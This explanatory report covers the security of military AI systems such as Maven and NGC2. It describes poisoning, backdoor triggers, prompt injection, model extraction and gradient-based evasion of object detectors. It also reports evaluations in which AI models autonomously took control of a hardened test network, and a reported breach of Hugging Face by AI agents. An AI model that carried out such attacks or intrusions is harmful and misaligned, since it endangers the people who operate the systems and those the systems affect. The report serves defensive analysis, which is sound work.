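# Securing Military AI Systems: Conventional Cyber Defence and Model-Specific Safeguards

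## What a military AI system consists of and how it can be attacked

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor, command system or support system in which a trained model does part of the work, together with the computers, data and links that the model depends on. Two bodies of practice, developed largely separately, protect such systems. Conventional cyber defence protects computers, networks and accounts, and works the same way whether or not a model runs on them. Model-specific safeguards address weaknesses in the model itself. An opponent may be able to make the model give a wrong answer without access to the computer it runs on, or may have corrupted the model before anyone installed it.

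The US Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops, is probably the best publicly documented system of this kind, and its use is spreading. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, now has access to it. Before 1 October 2026, the Corps's licence covered only certain units, and only over SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret material.

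### From the camera to the map

In a military AI system, a drone might film a road, an object detector might search the video for military vehicles, and a commander might see the results on a map. The Maven Smart System does this, among many other things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a count of 179 data sources for one US command's installation in 2024.

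The chain starts with the sensor, in this case a camera, which turns light into frames of pixels. Software then attaches the aircraft's position, height and heading to the video. Intel's *Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Blueprint* describes this arrangement in a generic public design. The position data matter as much as the picture, since a correctly recognised truck with the wrong coordinates will be mapped to the wrong stretch of road. A radio or satellite link carries the stream to the infrastructure layer on the ground, which consists of the hardware, operating systems, cloud services and networks that host the model. Some designs put the model on the aircraft instead. The defence publisher Janes described an earlier US project to build AI video processing into a sensor pod for the MQ-9 drone. This removes the need to send video to the ground for processing, but it means the model travels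 with the drone.

The detector itself is a long calculation. Write x for a frame, w for the weights (the numbers learned in training) and y for the output, a set of boxes that each carry a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. The detector computes

y = f(x, w).

Nobody writes w by hand. Developers collect training data, meaning images x₁, x₂, … on which people have already marked the right boxes y₁, y₂, …, and a training program searches for the w that makes the total error

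L(f(x₁, w), y₁) + L(f(x₂, w), y₂) + …

as small as possible, where L measures how far the detector's answer lies from the marked one. Maven's detectors learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Whatever the detector can do is in w, so whoever copies the weights has the model. The weights are also hard to inspect. A reviewer can read ordinary program code and, with luck, spot a malicious instruction; a file of several million numbers offers nothing so legible.

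Ordinary software surrounds the detector. It decodes the video, discards low-confidence boxes, locates the remaining ones on the ground and draws them. In Maven, yellow boxes mark possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The last part of the system is the user. An analyst checks the label, and an operator can then compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen, as CSIS describes. Maven also contains large language models that work with documents and answer questions, so some of its input is text.

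### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harm into three categories, which US law defines for all kinds of information. In the legal text reproduced in OpenJurist's *Section 3542 · Definitions*, confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. All three also apply to models, though integrity takes on a different meaning.

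An administrator can check the integrity of an ordinary file by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one on record. A model's integrity depends on how it behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a model perform against its intended objectives and give answers that suit the attacker. The detector may therefore miss a missile launcher because its crew laid something across the roof, even if every byte of w is exactly as the developers left it and the logs show no sign of tampering.

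Confidentiality covers the weights, the model's design and the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers in this field mostly call this "privacy", and that a model can leak such information through its answers alone. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) adds two military reasons to protect confidentiality: some models are trained on classified data, and knowing more about a model helps an opponent find ways to fool it, so a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity months later.

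Availability is the most familiar of the three. Saltini points out that ransomware and floods of traffic threaten AI systems much as they threaten any others. Models add a few variants, such as inputs that force the detector into unusually heavy computation. In its guide to cybersecurity for AI systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD) (2025) observes that confidentiality and integrity are often the primary objectives, but that availability is also required because warfighters need timely information. That ordering also seems right in the drone example, because staff notice a dead video feed at once but may never notice a missing box.

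### Three routes of attack

An attacker can reach the system through its computers, the inputs it accepts by design, or anything its owner obtained from others. For a defender, the route often matters more than the type of harm. Saltini's example of an integrity attack is altering drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. Access control and encryption are the natural defences against an intruder who alters the imagery on a ground-station server, but they do not help if the launcher's crew disguises it with paint and netting, because the camera is accurately recording what is there.

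Two public reference lists catalogue the attacks. The NIST taxonomy classifies them by the type of AI, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes attacks on the hosting platform, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), from a US non-profit research organisation, is broader and lists stolen passwords and phishing alongside attacks on models. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are general aims such as gaining entry or stealing data, each with specific techniques under it. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counted roughly 101 techniques in the May release. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional intrusions, and 14 of the 16 tactics are cross-referenced to an ATT&CK counterpart. The exceptions are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack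 on it. Much of an attack on an AI system is therefore likely to look familiar to a network defender, although attackers may pursue a familiar aim with an entirely new technique.

The first route, access to the computers, includes stolen accounts, unpatched servers, disloyal insiders and physical possession of a machine. Someone with that access can steal the weights by copying them, which MITRE lists as exfiltration by traditional cyber means. They could also replace the weights, edit the boxes after the detector produces them, or shut the service down. Most of this requires no knowledge of machine learning.

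Attacks on the second route, through accepted inputs, need no break-in. Evasion changes x but not w, using a printed pattern, a disguise or a decoy to make the detector return a wrong label or no box. Prompt injection plants instructions in material that a language model processes, such as a captured document, and the model follows them. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and trains a second model on the answers. Anyone can try this on a public chatbot, but an attacker needs an account or a captured device to query a detector on a secret network, so extraction is probably a lesser worry there than someone stealing the model directly.

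The third route exists because hardly any armed force builds the whole chain itself, so images, labels, pretrained weights, software libraries and chips come from outside. Poisoning corrupts the training data, the pairs of x and y, so that even an uncompromised training program produces a bad w. Saltini's worst case is a model that mistakes friendly forces for hostile ones. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a marking on a vehicle, so the model performs normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Suppliers can also pass on conventional malware, since some model file formats can run code when a user loads them.

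Several of these attacks use more than one route. Poisoned data may come with a bought dataset, or an intruder may write it into the training store, and MITRE lists both. An enemy who knows that patrol footage feeds the next round of training might stage scenes for the drone to film. Backdoors combine routes almost by definition. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the finished model receives. For example, one person could plant the behaviour through a supplier, and another could show the trigger to the camera much later.

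It is harder to establish how many of these attacks have actually happened. MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or, if real attackers have used it, realized. Evasion, training-data poisoning, prompt injection, extraction and compromise of AI suppliers are graded realized. Attacks through the physical scene in front of a sensor, as in the drone example, are graded demonstrated, as are backdoor triggers. Tampering with AI hardware in the supply chain is graded only feasible. However, these grades provide little evidence about attacks on armies. MITRE's entry for evasion, for example, covers malware detectors and biometric logins. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a survey from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues found little public knowledge of which attacks are carried out in practice, and they suspect that confidentiality keeps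 some studies from being published.

### Two kinds of safeguard

Conventional cyber defence includes identity checks, software patches, encryption, separate network zones and log monitoring. A server needs these whether or not it hosts an AI model. Model-specific safeguards apply to the trained model, its training data or its inputs and outputs. Brink and colleagues group them by stage of the model's life. Before training, developers can filter suspicious samples out of the data. During training, they can use adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled examples of attacks. In operation, several models can vote on each answer. An input filter can also reduce an image's colour depth, which leaves an attacker less room for small hidden changes.

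These measures have drawbacks. Adversarial training depends on how well the chosen examples represent unseen attacks, and a filter that coarsens the image may also discard detail that the detector needs. A deeper problem, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, is that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of formal proof that often shows a cryptographic method is secure under stated conditions, and defenders adopt most countermeasures because they appear to work. An official approving a system can therefore ask under what conditions its encryption is secure, but can mostly ask only which attacks the testers tried when assessing its adversarial training. Conventional defences also fail, usually because of the way people configure and use them.

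The distinction between conventional and model-specific measures is sometimes unclear. A rough test is whether a measure would still have a purpose if the system had no model. By this test, patching is conventional and adversarial training is model-specific. Access control on training data belongs to both kinds, since it uses the same permissions and logs that guard any database, but the harm it prevents is poisoning, which exists only because a model will learn from the data. A cap on queries per account also belongs to both, because administrators use it against overload and it slows extraction.

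Standards bodies are now working on this boundary between conventional and AI-specific security. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) summarises a January 2026 discussion of a draft AI version of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. NIST also reported there on AI additions to its general catalogue of security controls. The DoD guide allows a model to inherit protections from the infrastructure layer beneath it.

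### What is particular to the military case

A military object detector looks for people who do not want to be found and who choose what it films, whereas companies that run detectors in warehouses or on motorways can assume that little of what they film is meant to deceive the detector. MITRE's list of physical countermeasures includes disguises, decoys and printed patterns, as well as lasers and lamps aimed at the sensor. Network logs do not record an attack that uses only these methods.

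An adversary can also obtain a model by capturing equipment. If a drone runs its detector on board and comes down intact, the adversary may recover the weights, and with them much of the full knowledge of the model that specialists call white-box knowledge. According to MITRE, attacks optimised with such access are the most effective against that model. The adversary can test them on the captured copy, where the defender is unlikely to notice, and then use them against many devices that run the same model until their owner replaces the weights.

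Units in the field also lose their connections through jamming, terrain or their own radio silence. A drone without a link cannot fetch a patch or new weights, learn that headquarters has cancelled an account, or send its logs for review. Conventional defence depends on all of these. Safeguards that run on the device keep working, but only within the computing power available. Brink and colleagues warn that defences in operation must be efficient enough not to overburden the system.

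Classified networks keep most outsiders away, but they also severely limit the choice of models, as CSIS notes. Maven's language functions long depended on a single supplier, Anthropic, so a weakness in that one model would have affected every part of the system that used it. The number of people with access is also growing, and each new account is another that somebody could steal or misuse. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS, extrapolating from Palantir's claim about its growth, put the figure at roughly 80,000 in 2026.

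Finally, attacks on military models can get people killed. A contributor to The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, lists misdirected strikes and fratricide among the possible results. Terrill writes that, according to officials who spoke to reporters, US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Human review is supposed to catch mistakes, and CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour. The available figures cast some doubt on this. The head of the US agency for geospatial intelligence said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps ran its targeting cell in exercises with about 20 people. If a cell of that size split the review of 1,000 recommendations an hour, each member would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The two numbers come from different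 settings, and a real cell need not review everything the software proposes. But longer checks would slow targeting, and commanders wanted the system for its speed.

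## How network defence protects a military AI system, and how well it holds

An analyst with about a minute to check a targeting recommendation has to trust that the box on the screen is the one the detector drew, and that the detector is the one its developers trained. Conventional cyber defence protects both, because each of its main controls blocks particular things an intruder might do to a model.

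### What each control stops

Most of the controls depend on knowing who or what is making a request, so every user and every program has an account, including the program that loads the detector and the one that writes its boxes to a database. US forces mostly log in with a smart card that holds a cryptographic key, which is harder to steal than a password. Administrators then apply least privilege, giving each account only the permissions its job requires. In the drone example, an analyst could read the boxes and correct a label but could not open the file of weights. The program that runs the detector could read the weights but not change them. Only a release account could replace them, and the owner might require two engineers to approve each use of it. Someone who stole the analyst's login could still do harm by mislabelling vehicles on the map, but could not copy or replace the detector.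 Least privilege offers little protection against people who abuse permissions they need for their jobs, such as a labeller who deliberately assigns wrong labels.

Segmentation limits where a successful intruder can go next. Engineers divide the network into zones separated by firewalls that allow only listed kinds of connection. The training servers, which hold the labelled images, don't need to accept connections from the office e-mail network, so an intruder who tricks a clerk into opening a malicious attachment should find no direct route to the labels. Classified enclaves such as SIPRNet go further by separating a whole network from the public internet. But new weights, patches, maps and drone video must still enter an enclave, either through guarded gateways, which the military calls cross-domain solutions, or on removable media. A gateway can check an incoming weights file for known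 malware but cannot detect a backdoor in the weights themselves. In 2008, malware from an infected flash drive spread across both classified and unclassified US military networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010.

Encryption protects data where access rules cannot, such as on radio links and stolen disks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that militants in Iraq had recorded unencrypted video from US Predator drones with software that cost $26. Encrypting the link prevents this, and authenticating each message also stops an enemy from inserting altered frames into the video sent to the detector. Encrypting the disk makes a stolen copy of the weights useless without the key. However, a computer cannot evaluate f(x, w) on encrypted numbers at any practical speed, so it has to decrypt w into memory, where an intruder who controls the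 running server can read the weights.

To catch a swapped or edited model, engineers start from the fingerprint of the weights file, H(w), which is typically 256 bits long. Before release, the developers sign it with a secret key k:

s = Sign(k, H(w)).

Every machine in the field holds the matching public key. Before loading a file w′, it computes H(w′) and checks that s is a valid signature for the result. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same fingerprint. An intruder who can write to the disk but does not have k therefore cannot make the machine load an altered detector. Developers can sign a list of training images and labels in the same way, so that they can detect a later edit to even one label.

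A valid signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, the developers would sign a bad model without knowing it. An intruder with full control of the machine may also be able to disable the signature check, so designers prefer to anchor it in a chip that runs before the operating system starts.

Patches repair flaws in the software around the model, such as the operating system, the video decoder and the program that serves the detector's answers. Such a flaw might let an outsider without an account run commands on the server that holds the weights. Delaying a patch is dangerous because attackers can often use the published patch to find the flaw. But a patch can also break a working system, so military operators usually test it first.

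Logging and monitoring rarely prevent an attack by themselves. The system records logins, file access and running programs, and analysts in a security operations centre look for unusual activity, such as an account reading the whole weights file for the first time or a burst of label changes at night. If they react quickly, they can cut off an intruder who is copying the weights before the copy is complete. Investigators need the same records afterwards, for example to establish whether somebody altered a detector that has started to miss launchers and, if so, which missions used the altered version.

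Zero trust gives no user or device access by default, whereas older networks checked people at the edge and then largely trusted whoever was inside. In the reference design that NIST published in 2020, one component decides on every request based on the user, the state of the device and the sensitivity of the data, and another component close to the data enforces the decision. An intruder with the analyst's login would then be refused when connecting from an unknown laptop, or when asking for the weights, even from a desk inside headquarters. Zero trust is mostly a way of combining the other controls and applying them continuously. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy set the end of fiscal 2027 as the deadline for a basic version across the department. Zero trust is hardest to apply in tactical units, because a device that has lost its link has to rely on stored permissions, which may be out of date.

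### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control prototype

Several of these controls were missing from an early version of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2), which is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one pool of data. It also lets every level of command, from the individual soldier to a corps, run AI tools, according to *Army leaders*, a July 2026 US Army announcement. The weapons maker Anduril won a $100 million contract for the prototype in 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Eight weeks later, Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test.

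On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official who handled the NGC2 prototype's authorization to operate, signed an internal memo on the platform's security. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quoted Chiulli's judgement that the platform had critical deficiencies in its basic security controls, processes and governance. The fullest public account of the memo is a Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Any authorized user could reach every application and all data, regardless of clearance or need, and the platform kept no log of what users did. In Chiulli's words, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment.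 One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 unassessed vulnerabilities.

None of the public reporting on the memo mentions an AI model, but the same weaknesses would put one at risk. If a platform without least privilege also stores weights or labelled images, one stolen login is enough to copy them, and possibly to edit them. Without logs, nobody could later tell whether that had happened. A flaw in a third-party weather or messaging application could give an outsider the same access without a login. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access.

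Many of the flaws that code scanners report turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach, so a count of 200 findings overstates the number of ways an attacker could get in. The applications were already on the platform while the findings were still waiting for assessment, which is probably more worrying.

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, which may well be true but does not answer the complaint about access rules and third-party applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved the risks with the developer. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the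 most informative reply in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), where he said the company had simply turned on security features that its Lattice software already had but that the first prototype had left out.

Luckey meant this as a rebuttal, and it does suggest that the gaps were quick to close, but it also confirms that they existed. The developers had the controls available and built the first version without them, presumably because that was faster. An early prototype with test data can reasonably skip some security work. The danger is that people start using the prototype with real data before anyone adds the missing security. NGC2 was moving quickly, and by the end of September 2025 Anduril was advertising that soldiers had used its software to fire 26 live howitzer missions.

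The next detailed public account, Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* from August 2026, describes a large exercise in the Mojave Desert. By then, NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. They had excluded vendors that could not meet the requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

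That is a large change from a platform with no activity log, because a tool cannot detect unusual behaviour without a record of what is usual. Axios does not report what the investigators concluded, so the quarantine may have stopped either an intrusion or a harmless fault. In combat, a false alarm takes away a tool that soldiers are using, and an opponent who learns what triggers the quarantine could set it off on purpose. An hour without the application that marks friendly forces might do more damage than a slow intrusion would.

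The exercise also showed how field conditions can weaken security. With an earlier version of the tablet software, troops had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to change this so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. The change is sensible because people find ways around controls they cannot work with, but it makes a captured, logged-in tablet more useful to an enemy and makes security depend more on the background checks. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

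Nearly all of this evidence comes from officials and companies with an interest in the programme's success, and the Army is going ahead without waiting for more. It declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on 29 July 2026, while the general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized". Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that in September the Army began fielding a baseline version to III Armored Corps, the first unit to replace an older network with the new one under a consolidated process.

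### What testers find on military networks

NGC2's early problems continue a long record of weak security in US weapon programmes. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Many programme officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

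Two years later, in 2020, the Defense Department's Inspector General audited AI projects specifically and found similar weaknesses. The military organisations and contractors it audited did not consistently enforce strong passwords, lock idle machines, scan for vulnerabilities or check their networks for unusual activity. These projects held the training data and the models, so an intruder would not have needed expertise in machine learning to steal or alter them.

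The best recent evidence comes from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon official whose office independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 12 systems on survivability, their ability to keep working under attack. Six were survivable, two partially and four not, and the shortfalls came mainly from cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, the office had rated 40 of 132 systems survivable, about 30 percent.

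Twelve systems are too few to be confident that the rate rose from 30 to 50 percent. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would be rated survivable about one time in eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and the rating covers physical threats as well as cyber ones.

DOT&E's second source of evidence is its Cyber Assessment Program, which supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025. In many of them, red teams attacked the networks of operational commands as a capable adversary would, often during exercises. DOT&E reported that these teams now find it harder to gain and keep access. Defences may have improved, but the red teams may also have fallen behind, and DOT&E says they need more resources to increase their capabilities and capacity. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the public report does not give the numbers needed to tell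 how much each contributes. Commanders also remain cautious about letting red teams cause effects that might spoil an exercise, and DOT&E lists networks that were off limits to cyber testing among the general limitations of its evaluations.

Some improvements are more concrete. DOT&E wrote six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, a priority for US Indo-Pacific Command, and its developers could fix problems while they were still building it. Navy ships also reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E credits this to an embedded defence team and to responses that the defenders had prepared in advance. The rise in reports is an improvement because the ships had presumably been missing such incidents before.

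Detection is useful only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it, and the assessors repeatedly found gaps in this step. They reported deficiencies in how ships report and classify cyber incidents, in how the services share cyber intelligence, and in the reporting channels for the most highly classified networks. If an intruder alters a detector that several commands use and one command notices, the others will keep using it until the report reaches them.

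Physical access is another weak spot. In nine missions, teams tested the security of military buildings and at multiple sites found weaknesses that would have given intruders access to the networks inside. A multiyear assessment of Air Force research and development also found vulnerabilities that exposed data. The public report does not specify what the data were, but research networks are a likely place for models in training.

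DOT&E's broadest warning is about shared infrastructure. Cloud services let forces pool data and work more efficiently, but they also concentrate the risks of many missions in one place, and connections between systems magnify the effect of a local flaw. The office recommends department-wide defence, with global identity management and zero trust. A shared platform gives every AI model on it the same professional security, which is likely to be much better than a small project office could build, but one compromised administrator might reach all of the models at once.

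Very little of this testing has involved the models themselves. The office's list of fiscal 2025 activities includes a single AI event among 17 assessments of special capabilities. The office took part in an October 2024 exercise that paired attacking and defending AI tools, and it ran three working groups on methods. The record is therefore good evidence about the networks that models run on, but provides almost none about whether an intruder could have altered a model without anyone noticing.

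The number of published cyber failures could fall over the next few years without any improvement in security, because fewer people are looking for them. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that weapons were now more likely to reach units with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the services might use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid some testing requirements.

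### Attackers with AI models

The red teams behind these results were human, and DOT&E still wants to give them AI-enhanced tools. Real attackers may get such tools sooner. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network had many of the controls described above: separate zones for office, management and research computers, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on each machine. The builders did not plant any weaknesses.

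AISI told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to gain administrative control of the research zone and gave them no further guidance. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models carried out original security research and built their own tools.

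Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent (the twelfth root of 0.05). But that figure applies only to this network under these conditions, several of which favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. No human or AI defenders watched the network or responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials.

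Of these conditions, the lack of defenders matters most for a military network. Armed forces do have security operations centres, and the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, stressed that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable one. But the defenders would have to act quickly, because an attack that takes 15 hours can begin after the evening shift leaves and end before lunch. The incident reporting that DOT&E describes does not seem to always work that fast.

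The router error removed the obstacle of getting past the outer machines, which a military defender would certainly want to keep. The error matters less than it may seem, because zero trust assumes an intruder is already inside, and the controls meant to hold after that point failed. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company and probably makes it more like an isolated military network than most commercial networks are. It also had none of the careless users and forgotten old machines found in real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that it may have been more secure than many networks in actual use.

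An intruder with administrator access to a research zone can normally read or replace whatever the researchers keep there. In a defence laboratory, that could include weights, training data and, unless the developers guard it separately, the key used to sign models. With that key, the intruder could sign an altered model that every machine in the field would accept.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier and much easier test network. It succeeded in three of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on challenges rated hard rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any in the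 top category, "Elite". AI agents have also broken into real systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its production database.

British incident records are more reassuring. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the NCSC's 2026 review, reports that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 percent of incidents in large organisations began in one of four ordinary ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts. This is encouraging for conventional defence, because existing controls still address the weaknesses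 that most attackers exploit. However, the review covers the year to 31 August 2026, before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra that November. The records also cover mostly civilian organisations, and may omit foreign intelligence operations that those organisations did not notice.

For now, commercial safeguards and monitoring limit what most would-be attackers can do with the strongest models, but this may not last. Haigh expects models with downloadable weights to reach similar capability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Users can run such models on their own machines, where no company can monitor or block them. The timing is uncertain. AISI found that downloadable models had narrowed their lag in cyber skills, which had been six to 10 months in 2025, but cautioned that this does not show whether they will match the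 most recent jumps.

A classified enclave remains a serious obstacle even to an attacking AI model. The model needs a foothold inside and either a connection back out or enough computing power on site, and an enclave is designed to deny it both. The networks most exposed to cheap AI-driven attacks are therefore likely to be the less protected ones where contractors and military laboratories develop models, rather than the classified ones where commanders use them.

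### Defenders with AI models

Defenders can use the same skills, with some advantages. They can give a model a system's source code and full configuration, which an outside attacker has to guess at, and they can do so before the system goes into service. When AISI tried this on its own research platform, one model spent less than £150 to find a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The weakness closely resembles the one in the early NGC2 prototype. An AI-assisted review of that kind would cost a tiny fraction of a $100 million contract.

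The British government has also run two pilot schemes that used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across its systems, ITPro reported. Another project, DROMOS, found hundreds of potential issues in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, but people still have to work out which ones are real. In the United States, a June 2026 order dealt with an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Pooling reports of flaws can spare defenders a lot of duplicated work, but the owner of each system still has to test and install the repair.

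Defenders are likely to struggle with installing patches. In spring 2026 the NCSC warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes years of neglected flaws (iTnews, *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). It recommended automatic patching for all devices, and patches that take effect without a restart. By December, Haigh was advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor. The NCSC does not think patching alone can keep up, and wants manufacturers to use programming languages and designs that rule out whole classes of flaw.

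A military laboratory or data centre could follow most of this advice. Following it is much harder for equipment in the field, which is often out of contact. A vehicle's fire-control software may need new safety tests after any change, and an army cannot take an essential weapon offline just because its computers are out of date. AI has made flaws easy to find, but finding them was not always the main obstacle. The programme in GAO's 2018 report that had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities already had a list of all 20.

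## Deceiving a model through its sensors

An army could patch every flaw in a drone's network and still get wrong answers from the object detector, because the detector's input comes from a scene that the enemy partly controls. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without tampering with the model or its computer. Researchers do this easily with digital images but have had much more trouble with printed patterns on real vehicles, and the few field tests have produced conflicting results about how well it works.

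### How a small change crosses the boundary

A simplified model might only decide whether a picture contains a truck. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers, or one point in a space with that many dimensions. The model divides this space into a "truck" region and a "no truck" region, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Training puts most of the training pictures on the correct side of the boundary, but it doesn't ensure they are far from it.

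During training, developers vary the weights w to make the error L small. An attacker holds w fixed and varies the picture to make L large:

maximise L(f(x + δ, w), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the original picture, y is the correct answer, δ is the change to the picture, and ε is the most that any single colour value may move. With colour values between 0 and 1, researchers often set ε to 8/255, a change people barely notice. To find δ, the attacker calculates the gradient, a list of slopes that shows whether raising each colour value slightly would increase or decrease L. The attacker then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases L, trims any total change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats.

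Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. Suppose the model adds up the colour values, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.001, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. If all 150,528 values move by 8/255 in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the total shifts by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only 0.012, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that neural networks, though not simple sums, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. A detector may therefore work well despite grain and haze but fail on a designed change that is no larger.

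A white-box attacker has the model's weights and design, which are needed to calculate the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker has neither, but one who can submit pictures and see the model's answers can work out roughly which changes help, though this can take thousands of queries. An attacker who cannot query the model has to build the change on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions*, describes this transfer between models as a way to approximate a white-box attack.

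### Why a secure network passes the picture on

Encryption, malware scans and signed weights do not stop a disguised launcher from deceiving a drone's model, even when all three work correctly. The launcher's crew changes the scene before the drone's camera records it, so the model receives an ordinary video frame.

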